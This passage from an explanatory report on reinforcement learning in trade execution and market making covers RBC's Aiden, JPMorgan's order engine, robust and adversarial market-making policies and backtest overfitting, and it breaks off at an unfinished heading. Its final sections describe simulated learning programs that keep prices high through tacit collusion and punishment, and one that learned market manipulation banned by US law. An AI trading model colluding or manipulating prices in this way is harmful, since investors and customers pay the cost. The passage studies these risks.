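The version with the lowest slippage had a higher market impact than either standard schedule. Its whole advantage came from selling when the price happened to be good, which may have been luck, since there was only one test day. The team suspects that RL lowered slippage through market risk because it was easier to reduce than impact.

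The one-peak version trained on impact is more convincing. It cut market impact by about a quarter compared with TWAP by trading after the lunch break, when the market was busiest and a large order stands out less. All of its saving came from this lower impact, since its market risk was slightly worse than TWAP's. The other policy had lower total slippage, so a bank that knew only that figure would have chosen it instead.

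Even the impact figures depend on the simulator's formula for how prices react to orders. Olby and colleagues fitted that formula to the overall balance of buying and selling in each second of real trading. In the formula, doubling the excess of buying over selling raises the price move by about 63%. But good news makes people buy and also raises the price directly, so some of the estimated impact may be the effect of news. All four researchers also work for Simudyne, the company that makes the simulator.

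### RBC's Aiden

RBC launched Aiden in October 2020 for shares in the US and Canada, after five years of experiments with deep learning, according to WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (2021). The client decides what to trade and how much, and the order has to be finished within a set time. The policy decides how many shares to trade at each step and is rewarded for good prices, according to *About Aiden*, a page from RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research institute.

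The original version aims to match or beat VWAP. In *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, Hilton, a senior manager at RBC, writes that it uses more than 200 market inputs. Hilton also describes a second version, Aiden Arrival, which the bank introduced in North America in 2022. It aims to reduce slippage against the arrival price, uses more than 300 inputs and has more actions to choose from.

The arrival price is a harder target to meet than VWAP. A policy can do well against VWAP by trading in step with everyone else, even if its own orders push up the market price. That increase counts as a cost when the policy is measured against the arrival price.

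Hilton writes that the network has discretion "within guardrails" but doesn't say what they are. They might limit Aiden's share of the market's trading volume or the prices it can accept. Outsiders also can't tell whether the guardrails are hard constraints that a separate program enforces or penalties in the reward.

It is also unclear how much Aiden learns while it is running. Hilton says it learns "both during and after the trade". That could mean the network itself changes during live trading, much as DiDi's location values do, or that a fixed network responds to new market data and the bank retrains it later. The second arrangement is easier to test, because the bank can check the exact network that will handle the next order.

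RBC's evidence for Aiden's performance is a brief claim in its launch statement, which appears in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020). RBC says that Aiden VWAP "significantly" reduced slippage against VWAP in US shares under a standardised evaluation designed to remove bias. It does not give the size of the reduction, the number of orders or the algorithm used for comparison. It also says, without giving figures, that Aiden adapted to the sudden market changes of the COVID-19 pandemic and kept up its performance.

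RBC has since launched Aiden VWAP in the UK and the rest of Europe. In 2025, *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* reported that the bank planned to use the same technology for currencies and interest-rate products. Currency trading is spread over many banks and platforms, with no complete public record of prices and volumes, so it would be harder to build a simulator or check claims about performance against VWAP.

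This expansion is some evidence that Aiden works, since a bank has little reason to extend a product that gives its clients worse prices. But a bank might also extend a product because clients like the idea of AI, or because it performs about as well as the old one and costs less to maintain.

### JPMorgan's order placement engine

JPMorgan has said more about how it designed its system. In *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (2018), Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues at the bank write that it was already running the second generation of an RL engine for placing limit orders. The bank's older algorithms had grown to tens of thousands of lines of hand-written code as programmers kept adding rules for special cases.

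The engine handles a narrow part of the job. Its policy chooses the size and price of each order and how long to leave it in the market, according to *The latest in LOXM* (Informa Connect, 2018), a report on a talk by Glukhov about the bank's AI trading program. The bank trained the policy on simulated orders and their simulated market impact.

Even this narrow task is large for RL. A policy that can revise its orders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 200 moves in a game of Go. Each decision can also combine several orders at different prices. A trade that looks bad when it happens may turn out well by the end of the day, so it is hard to determine which decisions the policy should repeat.

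JPMorgan dealt with this by training separate small policies for short tasks, such as placing an order that waits for a good price or one that trades immediately. Another policy learns to combine them over a longer period. The bank also limited the range of actions. Bacoyannis and colleagues say the layered structure makes the system easier to understand, since staff can examine each part separately.

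### What the reward leaves out

Clients often want more than a good price. Suppose a fund is selling £10 million of British shares and buying £10 million of Japanese ones, and asks the bank to keep the two amounts roughly equal throughout the day. A policy rewarded on each order separately may finish the easy British sales first because that costs less. Both orders might get excellent prices, but the fund would spend several hours holding too much cash and too few shares.

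Bacoyannis and colleagues distinguish between actions that are bad because they lead to bad outcomes and actions that are bad because someone has prohibited them. RL can learn from experience to avoid the first kind, but developers have to add rules against the second kind if neither the market nor the past data contains a penalty for it.

European rules on *best execution* also require a bank to seek the best possible result for its client, taking the client's instructions into account. Bacoyannis and colleagues write that in some regions, a bank must be able to explain how its algorithm's actions achieve this, and the algorithm must not disrupt the market. The rules on trading controls, which the Knight Capital failure made prominent, apply too.

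A bank therefore has to be able to explain the policy's decisions, however well the policy performs. According to Informa Connect, Glukhov said in his 2018 talk that the bank could not simply tell clients and regulators "that's what the machine tells us". RBC built a tool called Aiden Insights, which its staff use to explain to clients how the algorithm is responding to the market.

*Using AI to Develop Optimal Trade Execution Strategies* (Kitikov, Maxwell and Papka, 2026) gives an example of what such explanations might look like. The team, from the University of Exeter, came second in a student competition run by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. Their program gives a short reason for every decision, for example that it sold 8% less than the standard schedule because the market was stable and easy to trade in.

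A sentence like that is easy to read but may not give the real reason for the decision. One way to check is to change the input it mentions. If the program sold less because the market was easy to trade in, it should sell more in the same situation with fewer waiting orders. If its decision stays the same, the explanation is wrong. Even a correct explanation doesn't show that the client got a good price. Only a comparison over many orders can show that.

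Kitikov and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 basis points over TWAP in simulations, or nearly $10,000 on a $5 million sale of an S&P 500 index fund. Such funds trade in huge volumes, so a $5 million order should hardly move the price. Most of the gain probably came from the timing of sales, as with the best policy in the Hong Kong experiment. The gain was larger when prices were falling, which fits this explanation because selling earlier then gets a better price. The team acknowledges that the advantage was small and noisy, and that live trading would add fees, delays and unfamiliar market conditions.

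### Why live use and a lack of evidence can go together

Rawat's survey of RL in the field lists order execution among its "contrast cases", not its confirmed deployments, and its example is the 2006 study, which used historical data. This doesn't contradict the banks' announcements. RBC and JPMorgan could be using RL on real orders without having published results documented well enough for the survey to count them as confirmed deployments.

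A bank has good reasons to keep such results private, since its trading methods are valuable to competitors and other traders could profit from knowing how its software behaves. Bacoyannis and colleagues explain that execution software is designed to blend in with the market, because unusual orders reveal what the client is doing. If other traders learned that a policy always buys faster near the end of an order, they could buy shares just beforehand and sell them to it at a higher price.

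Measuring a small gain also takes a lot of orders. Suppose a new algorithm saves one basis point, and slippage against the arrival price has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 50$ basis points from one order to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of $\delta = 1$ at the usual 5% significance level, a bank that assigns orders at random needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 39{,}200$$

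orders in each group. Slippage against VWAP usually varies less, because a movement that affects the whole market changes the benchmark too. With a standard deviation of 10 basis points, 1,568 orders per group would be enough. This may be one reason to begin with a VWAP algorithm, as RBC did, although its result says less about market impact.

A large bank can collect that many orders, but a single client usually can't. A client who split 200 orders evenly between two algorithms could detect with the same reliability only a difference of about 20 basis points or more, measured against the arrival price. Clients can still compare the prices they get from different banks, but they have to take small claimed improvements largely on trust.

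The bank could publish a useful test without revealing how the algorithm works. It could assign orders at random to the old and new algorithms and report the number of orders, their typical size, the average slippage against both benchmarks and the margin of error. It would have to avoid running orders for the same share in both groups at the same time, because one order could move the price for the other.

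### What the research literature adds

*Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) reviews 167 studies selected from almost 2,000. The largest group, with 62 studies, covers algorithmic trading, including order execution. Most of these report that RL clearly outperformed traditional methods, but researchers have less reason to publish when their policy fails to beat a simple schedule.

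Hoque and colleagues conclude in their review that implementation quality and market knowledge matter more than the choice of RL algorithm. This is plausible, since a policy trained on the wrong model of market impact will do badly whichever algorithm it uses, but their statistical evidence for it is weak. Because real performance data is often confidential, they created 167 artificial studies that imitate patterns in the literature and analysed those, so their analysis can only recover the patterns they put in.

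CFA Institute's *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends that firms wanting to try RL move in stages. A firm starts with historical data, tests the policy in a realistic simulator and then runs it in *shadow mode*, where it makes decisions alongside the existing system but sends no orders. The policy trades only after these stages, with hard limits, human approvals and a kill switch. It also recommends recording every situation, action and outcome, and tracking the implementation shortfall of each order.

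Shadow mode can show whether the software crashes, proposes strange orders or meets conditions unlike those in its training data. It can't measure market impact, because the orders never reach the market. The policy's estimated results are therefore too good, for the same reason as in a replay. Small live orders are the next step, but they have little impact, so good results with them may not carry over to large ones. The pattern of other traders' orders can also change, a problem that market makers face all day.

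### Doubts about autonomous traders

In late 2026, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised in *An agentic bank?* that banks' claims about adopting AI be taken "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition of adoption or way to measure the return on the investment. In November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of AI agents going rogue and the value of human relationships.

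These doubts are mostly about systems much broader than Aiden. An autonomous trader would decide what to buy or sell and how much to risk, while Aiden decides only how to carry out a client's order. A mistake by Aiden could still be expensive, but the client should lose only part of the order's value, as long as the software never trades more than the client asked for.

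## Market making: when the pattern of orders changes

When a bank sells a million shares in small pieces, the buyer is often a *market maker*, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share and earns the difference between its two prices. A long run of sales is dangerous for a market maker because it ends up holding shares while their price falls. In a simulator study from September 2026, an RL market maker made money while buy and sell orders were balanced and lost money when they stayed one-sided for long periods. Retraining restored about a third of the profit.

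### Earning the spread

Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $99.99 (the *bid*) and to sell one at $100.01 (the *ask*). If one customer sells it a share and another buys one, it earns the *spread* of two cents and holds no shares. If 1,000 customers each sell it a share and nobody buys, it holds 1,000 shares. A ten-cent fall in the price then costs it $100, which is as much as it earns from 5,000 pairs of offsetting trades.

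A market maker with too much stock can lower both prices, so that more people buy from it and fewer sell to it. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, worked out how far to move them. Their rule calculates a *reservation price*, $r$, which is what a share is worth to a dealer who already holds $q$ of them, and places the bid and ask at equal distances on either side:

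$$r = s - q\,\gamma\sigma^2(T-t), \qquad \text{spread} = \gamma\sigma^2(T-t) + \frac{2}{\gamma}\ln\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{k}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the mid-price (halfway between the market's best bid and ask), $\sigma$ is the volatility and $T-t$ is the time left. In this formula $\gamma$ is the dealer's dislike of risk, not a discount factor, and $k$ sets how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price.

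The paper's simulation uses $s = 100$, $\sigma = 2$, $T = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $k = 1.5$. At the start, a dealer with no stock quotes about $99.15 and $100.85. A dealer holding two shares has a reservation price of $99.20 and quotes about $98.35 and $100.05, so the next trade is eleven times as likely to be a sale as a purchase.

The rule assumes that buy and sell orders arrive equally often, at a constant average rate, and that the price has no tendency to rise or fall. It also responds to recent orders only through $q$, so it adjusts to a run of sales only after the dealer has bought the shares.

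### A simulated market with one-sided orders

*Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (Moret and Lillo, 2026) tested an RL market maker in a simulated order book where every order arrives at random. In each unit of time, about three new limit orders, 2.8 cancellations and 0.2 market orders arrive, each for one share. Orders at the same price wait in a queue, and the oldest trades first. The policy's quotes join these queues and affect what happens next, which a replay of recorded orders would not allow. But the simulated traders have no strategy, so they never try to exploit the market maker.

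The policy is a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action and picks the one with the highest estimate. About once per unit of time, it receives the spread, the number of orders waiting near the best prices, and its own stock, and chooses one of six pairs of quotes. For example, it can match the best bid and ask one tick (the smallest price step) above the best ask. The program withdraws the bid or the ask when the stock reaches its limit, which keeps it between −8 and 8 shares. A stock of −8 means the market maker is *short*, having sold eight shares it doesn't own and must buy back later.

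The reward for each trade is the gap between the trade price and the mid-price just afterwards, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the market maker's inventory. The reward excludes later changes in the value of that inventory, so the penalty has to stand in for them, but it is the same whether the price is moving for or against the market maker.

Moret and Lillo compared the policy with GLFT, a later version of the Avellaneda-Stoikov rule that doesn't depend on a closing time. With balanced orders, the policy earned more on average than GLFT at similar levels of variability, over 10,000 simulated runs per setting. With a constant imbalance, GLFT lost money once the share of buy orders was more than about eight percentage points from 50%, while the policy stayed profitable between roughly 40% and 60%.

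In the harder test, the share of buy orders jumped at random to a new level between 20% and 80% and stayed there for an average of 60 market orders. The RL policy received no signal when the level changed. GLFT roughly broke even when each level lasted 15 orders on average, and lost more the longer the levels lasted. The RL policy repeatedly hit its stock limit and also lost money.

The paper's estimates of price movements help to explain why. Sixty market orders take about 300 units of time. If 80% of them are purchases, the price rises by about 0.03 ticks per unit of time, or nine ticks in all. A market maker that is short eight shares throughout loses 72 ticks. Even if it traded with all 60 orders at half a tick from the mid-price, it would earn only 30 ticks. Inventory stayed within the eight-share limit at every step, but the limit did not cap the loss.

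| Training | Test market | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced orders | Balanced orders | 100% | 10% |
| Balanced orders | Changing regimes | −39% | 34% |
| Changing regimes, two extra signals | Changing regimes | 37% | 11% |

The percentages are relative to the average profit in the first row. They come from 100 runs of 100,000 events and exclude fees and the cost of selling off any final stock.

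### Two signals and harder practice

The last row is a separate policy, trained on changing regimes with two extra inputs. One comes from a *change-point detector*, which estimates the current share of buy orders. After each market order, the detector estimates the chance that the next order is a purchase for every possible starting point of the current regime. If the regime began ten orders ago and eight of those were purchases, the estimate is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75%. Starting points that predicted the latest order well gain weight. The detector also includes a small probability, $h$, that a new regime has just begun at each order, which is about 1.7% for regimes averaging 60 orders. The network receives the weighted average of these estimates and the likely age of the regime.

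The other input measures which of the market maker's own quotes is more likely to trade next. Each quote scores 1 divided by one plus the number of orders ahead of it in the queue. With $O^b$ for the bid's score and $O^a$ for the ask's, the signal is

$$x = \frac{O^b - O^a}{1 + O^b + O^a}$$

A bid at the front of its queue scores 1, and an ask with three orders ahead of it scores 0.25. The signal is then 0.75/2.25 = 0.33, which means the market maker is more exposed to buying than to selling.

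Moret and Lillo tested the signals together with the new training, so it is unclear how much each signal helped. The two policies also had different discount factors. The first used 0.97 per event, which gives a horizon of about 33 events, in which roughly one market order arrives. The second used 0.999, which gives a horizon of about 1,000 events. Some of the improvement may come from the longer horizon alone. The detector also had an advantage because its assumptions about how regimes begin and end matched the simulator's.

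The retrained policy stayed profitable when the average regime lasted anywhere from 15 to 240 orders. Its average profit fell by 6.1% when the typical length varied from one regime to the next, and by 15.8% when one-sided pressure also tended to continue in the same direction.

Moret and Lillo then trained the policy further on a pool of 256 scenarios of these two harder kinds. After each run, the program updated the scenario's difficulty score, based on profit minus a penalty for stock, and chose difficult scenarios more often. No scenario had more than a 5% chance of being chosen, and the program regularly replaced the easiest ones. Average profit rose by about 14% in the test with varying lengths and 17% in the test with continuing pressure. The standard deviation fell by about a quarter in both.

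A control policy received the same amount of extra training, but with every scenario equally likely, to separate the effect of reweighting from that of the extra training. The reweighted policy earned 9.4% more than the control in one test and 7.0% more in the other, which implies that the extra training alone added about 4% and 9%, respectively. This comparison rests on one training run for each policy. The extra training also used the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the tests no longer measured performance in unfamiliar conditions.

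Moret and Lillo acknowledge that their results need checking against real order data and in simulators whose traders respond to one another. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) uses a simulator with a limited form of this interaction, in which some traders react to an imbalance in the order book by trading in the same direction.

### The price of robustness

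Suppose a firm has to choose between two market-making policies. Policy A earns 10 on a calm day and loses 30 on a trending one. Policy B earns 6 on a calm day and loses 2 on a trending one. If a fraction $p$ of days are trending, their average profits are

$$A: 10 - 40p, \qquad B: 6 - 8p$$

A earns more than B on average only when $p$ is below 4/32, or 12.5%. If 5% of days are trending, A earns 8.0 a day and B earns 5.6, so a firm that chooses B gives up 2.4 a day for its protection. If 20% are trending, A earns 2.0 and B earns 4.4.

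A year of data may not be enough to settle the choice. If 31 of 250 trading days were trending, the estimated share is 12.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 17%. Trending days also tend to cluster, which makes the true uncertainty larger, and their share may change next year.

A *robust decision process* plans for the worst case in a range, as robust shields do, but applies this to the reward instead of a safety limit. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version. The developer starts with a best-guess model and draws an *uncertainty set* around it, containing every model within a chosen distance, or radius. Training then maximises the value under the worst model in the set:

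$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')\big]$$

This is the usual RL equation for the value of action $a$ in state $s$, except that the next state comes from the least favourable model in the set, $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$.

In the example, suppose the best guess is that 5% of days are trending. With a radius of five percentage points, the worst case is 10%, where A earns 6.0 and B earns 5.2, so the method picks A. With a radius of ten points, the worst case is 15%, where A earns 4.0 and B earns 4.8, so it picks B. The method can find the best policy for a given radius, but it can't determine which radius is right.

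The standard method also chooses the worst model separately for each state and action, which keeps the calculation manageable. For a market maker, the worst case can then be a market where the price falls whenever the market maker holds stock and rises whenever it is short. No real market moves against a trader that consistently, so the resulting policy may be too cautious.

### Training against an adversary

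A second learning program can search for the conditions in which a market maker performs badly. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) was the first paper to apply this idea to market making. It turned the Avellaneda-Stoikov model into a game in which an adversary set the price drift, the rate at which orders arrived and the depth of the order book at every step, all within fixed ranges. The adversary's reward was the market maker's loss.

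The table shows how policies with different training performed in the same standard market, with no adversary present.

| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 67.0 | 12.0 |
| Random conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals only | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| Adversary controls book depth only | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Adversary controls price drift only | 65.5 | 6.9 |
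| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 |
| Standard market, small penalty on stock | 66.1 | 7.4 |

Training against the full adversary cut the standard deviation by 44% and average wealth by only 3%. Almost all of the effect came from the adversary's control of the price. It learned to push the price down when the market maker held stock and up when it was short, so the market maker learned to keep its positions small. An adversary that controlled only order arrivals or book depth made trades rarer, and the market maker learned nothing useful about risk from it. Adversarial training can therefore give no protection if the developer varies the wrong conditions.

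In the last row, a small penalty on stock, with no adversary, achieved most of the same reduction in risk and kept slightly more of the profit, which weakens the case for an adversary. To set this penalty, the developer has to know in advance that stock is the danger, but that is well known in market making. *Robust Market Making* (2025) gives an adversarially trained policy another defence, the option of not quoting at all.

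### The average of the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average result in the worst share of cases, for example the worst 10%. Suppose again that 5% of days are trending. Half of policy A's worst 10% of days are trending and half are calm, so its CVaR is (−30 + 10)/2 = −10. B's is (−2 + 6)/2 = 2. A firm that maximises this measure picks B, even though A earns more on average. If the firm used the worst 50% of days instead, A would score 6.0 and B 5.2, so it would pick A. The two policies score equally when the firm uses the worst 40% of days, because trending days then make up 12.5% of the days counted.

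CVaR thus gives extra weight only to bad outcomes that occur in the data or simulator. If the simulator never produces a trending day, A scores 10 and B scores 6, no matter how small a share of the worst days the firm considers.

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, used CVaR to judge policies in 19 simulated markets. They extended Spooner and Savani's adversary so that it could also make orders arrive in clusters and make each trade move the price. They also gave the market maker a network with memory. In a market with strong upward drift, clustering and price impact, CVaR (the average of the worst 10% of results) was −4.9 after ordinary training, 4.5 with the older kind of adversary and 10.7 with the new method.

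These gains may partly reflect short training, since a method that looks more robust early in training may just learn faster. Yang and Xu trained each policy for 800,000 steps, the equivalent of 4,000 full runs, while Spooner and Savani used a million runs. In the standard market, which has the same settings in both studies, Yang and Xu's ordinary policy earned 15 and their best one earned 27, compared with about 67 in Spooner and Savani's 2020 experiments.

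### Picking a winner from past data

Developers usually train many versions of a trading policy and keep the one with the best backtest. If 50 worthless policies differ only by luck, the best will score about 2.2 standard deviations above zero on average. *Backtest overfitting* means choosing a policy that fits chance patterns in past data and won't do as well on new data.

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, measured how often this happens. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each of several RL methods on prices of ten cryptocurrencies from February to April 2022. They then cut the returns into 14 blocks and, for every way of dividing the blocks into two halves, found the best of the 50 combinations on one half and checked its rank on the other. The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of divisions in which the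 winner falls below the median on the other half. Choosing at random would give about 50%.

The last column of the table shows returns in May and June 2022, when the market crashed twice. TD3 and SAC, like PPO, are standard RL algorithms.

| Policy | Winner falls below median | Return in later test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard cross-validation | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| PPO, Gort and colleagues' method | 8.0% | −35.0% |
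| TD3, Gort and colleagues' method | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| PPO, one validation period | 17.5% | −49.4% |
| SAC, Gort and colleagues' method | 21.3% | −59.5% |
| Equal amounts of all ten | not applicable | −47.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted policies earned more. The table gives this little support, since the policy with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than the one at 17.5%. The measure compares a policy with 49 others and doesn't show whether any of them makes money. It also tests them on other parts of the same three months, not on a later market.

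The later test also leaked future data to the RL policies. All of them sold everything when an index of market volatility passed 90.1. The team had set that threshold from the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, so a trader in April could not have known it.

The measure works only if it includes every version the developer tried. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) enforces this by logging each trial automatically and calculating the probability from the complete log. Many studies provide much less documentation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) reports a 55.5% annual return for its best policy, but acknowledges that it tested only two years, used only companies that survived the whole period, and did not report how much results varied between training runs.

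Choosing a trading policy before seeing the test period doesn't protect it against a change of market regime. Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, chose a Bitcoin policy this way. They tried 180 combinations of settings for each algorithm and judged them by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by its standard deviation. During the validation period, from January 2023 to August 2024, Bitcoin rose by 289%. Holding it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.95, so the selection may have favoured policies that had only learned to hold Bitcoin. In the test period, from August 2025, Bitcoin fell by 34%. They report a pronounced gap between validation and test results, and attribute it mainly to this change of regime. The algorithm that did best on Bitcoin in the test, with a return of 1.6%, was not the one they had chosen.

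### Noticing a change while trading

A firm can also run policy A and switch to B when the market starts to trend, but it has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Suppose an alarm sounds after a set number of buy orders in a row. In a balanced market, such runs happen by chance. The table shows how often they happen, and how long the alarm takes on average once 80% of orders are buy orders.

| Buys in a row needed | Average orders between false alarms | Average orders before a real trend sets it off |
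|---|---|---|
| 6 | 126 | 14 |
| 8 | 510 | 25 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 42 |

Waiting for ten buys almost eliminates false alarms. But regimes in Moret and Lillo's simulator last 60 orders on average, so most of an average regime would be over before the alarm sounded.

Their change-point detector faces the same trade-off through $h$, the assumed chance of a change at each order. A balanced market produces $n$ buys in a row with probability $1/2^n$. The detector assumes that a new regime could have any share of buys from 0% to 100%, which makes the probability of the same run $1/(n+1)$. The odds that a new regime began with the run, rather than that the balanced one continued, are therefore

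$$\frac{h}{1-h}\cdot\frac{2^n}{n+1}$$

If the developer expects a change every 60 orders, these odds exceed 1:1 after ten buys. It takes seven buys if the developer expects a change every 15 orders, and twelve if every 240. The network receives a continuous estimate instead of an alarm, so it can adjust its quotes gradually, but a wrong $h$ still makes the estimate react too sharply or too slowly.

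Using B on a calm day costs 4, while using A on a trending day costs 28. Switching to B therefore has the lower expected cost once the chance of a trend passes 4/(4 + 28), which is again 12.5%, so the firm needn't wait for even odds. If any new regime means a trend and the firm expects a new regime every 60 orders, six buys in a row are enough to justify switching.

That calculation leaves out the cost of switching. In Moret and Lillo's simulator, as on most exchanges, a market maker that changes a quote's price goes to the back of the queue at the new price, so frequent false alarms would make it lose trades. Rivals might also set off the alarm on purpose.

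## Trading agents that learn to collude or manipulate

A trading policy can do harm by earning the profit its developer asked for. In simulations, learning programs have kept prices away from the competitive level without communicating, and one learned a form of market manipulation that US law bans. There is little evidence of either in live trading so far. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market.

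### High prices without an agreement

When learning bidders competed in Alibaba's advertising auctions, much of their gain disappeared. Learning programs can also end up competing too little. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed this for shop prices in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using *Q-learning*. This simple form of RL keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After each decision, the program moves one entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the situation it reached:

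$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) rebuilt a simulated market in which two firms sold similar products and each let its own program choose one of 15 prices. The programs knew only the last price each firm had charged. The study trained 1,024 pairs of them. Each unit cost 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 1.93. On average, the programs settled at about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price.

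In this market, each firm earns 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the joint-profit price. If one firm then cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.20, so undercutting is more profitable for one period. Calvano and colleagues argued that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. When they forced one program to cut its price once, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. A program can learn this without knowing that it has a rival, because it only has to learn that low prices tend to lead to poor rewards later.

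### Two traders with the same information

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* whether the same thing could happen in a financial market, where traders with private information collude by trading less, because large orders move the price and use up their advantage.

Suppose two traders both know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and every 1,000 units they buy between them raises the price they pay by $1. If each buys 3,000 units, the price rises by $6, which leaves a profit of $6 per unit, so each earns 3,000 × $6 = $18,000. The table shows the first trader's profit, then the second's.

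| | Second buys 3,000 | Second buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **First buys 3,000** | $18,000, $18,000 | $15,000, $20,000 |
| **First buys 4,000** | $20,000, $15,000 | $16,000, $16,000 |

Each trader earns more by buying 4,000 than 3,000, whatever the other does, so two traders who each maximise today's profit both buy 4,000 and make $16,000 each. They would both earn more if each bought 3,000, but either could then gain $2,000 by switching to 4,000.

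The paper's market repeats this game with a new short-lived asset each period, such as an option about to expire. Two Q-learning programs have access to the asset's true value. *Noise traders* buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sees only the combined order from the programs and the noise traders, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the error in the price.

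Each program chooses from 15 order sizes based on the current asset's value and the last asset's value and price. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, each time until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

### Punishment through the price

A trader in this market can't see the other's orders but may be able to infer them from the price. In the example, the price rises by $6 if both traders buy 3,000 and by $7 if one buys 4,000 instead. If noise traders move the price by only a few cents, a trader can easily tell these two cases apart.

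Suppose both traders buy 4,000 for a while after a $7 rise. Each loses $2,000 per period compared with restraint. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, one such period costs a trader who cheated $1,900, slightly less than the $2,000 gained by cheating. Two periods cost $3,705, which is enough to deter cheating.

The programs learned something similar when there was little noise. After Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period, both traded heavily in the next, and some of the effect lasted one more period. The programs also reacted to chance changes in noise traders' orders. A change of 0.25% of a program's typical order had no effect, but changes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off heavy trading of about the same size. When the team hid the previous price from the programs, the excess profit disappeared.

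### Giving up too soon on large orders

If noise traders move the price by $20 in either direction, nobody can detect a $1 difference, so punishment is impossible. The programs still traded too little because they had learned the wrong values for their actions.

Suppose a program correctly values a large order at 16 and a small one at 15. The large order either earns 100 or loses 68, with equal odds, depending on noise. With a step size of 0.1 and ignoring later rewards, one bad result lowers the program's estimate for large orders to 16 + 0.1 × (−68 − 16) = 7.6. The program then switches to small orders and stops collecting the data that would correct its estimate. One good result would raise the estimate to 24.4, but the program would keep placing large orders, and their results would bring the estimate back toward 16.

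Only bad luck, therefore, does lasting damage to an estimate. Random exploration can correct this, but the programs explore less as training goes on. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so both programs tend to abandon them, and both earn more as a result. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". When they forced one program to trade more in a noisy market, it made more money and the other program did not react.

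### The effect on profits and prices

With little noise, the programs earned about 10% more than competitive traders would have, close to the 12.5% that a perfect cartel of two would gain. In the example, the programs' result corresponds to each trader ordering about 3,500 units. Each trader's profit rises 9%, from $16,000 to $17,500, and the pricing error grows 25%, with the price ending up $5 below the asset's true value instead of $4.

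Excess profit was high when there was very little noise or a great deal, and lower in between. It generally shrank as the number of programs rose towards nine. In the low-noise market, almost all of this profit came from the investors who ignored news. In a noisy market, where noise traders' orders were about as large as the programs' orders, these investors lost 88 per period, noise traders lost 20, each program earned about 54, and the market maker broke even.

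### Is it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that prices in the Calvano market are high, but they dispute the explanation. They froze their trained programs and repeated the test. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival also cut in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. But the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs when they forced the first program to raise its price, which would be an odd response if the cuts were punishment for undercutting. In nine pairs out of ten, the two programs ended up at the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from any starting point, so the return to high prices after a cut is little evidence of why they are high.

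In their more damaging test, they calculated the best possible response to each frozen program. Cutting the price once, to the level that maximises immediate profit, failed to raise overall profit in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would expect. The best longer sequence of prices raised profit by 17.5% on average. So the threat deterred one simple form of cheating but not the most profitable one, which the programs had never found.

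*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a more conventional pattern for a neural network, which lowered its price after a rival's cut and generally raised it after a rival's increase. Dou and colleagues checked that small deviations weren't profitable in their quiet market, but that check could miss the longer kind of deviation that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found. The excess profit of Dou and colleagues' programs disappeared without the last price, which is better evidence that the programs relied on a signal from the market.

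### Could it happen in a real market?

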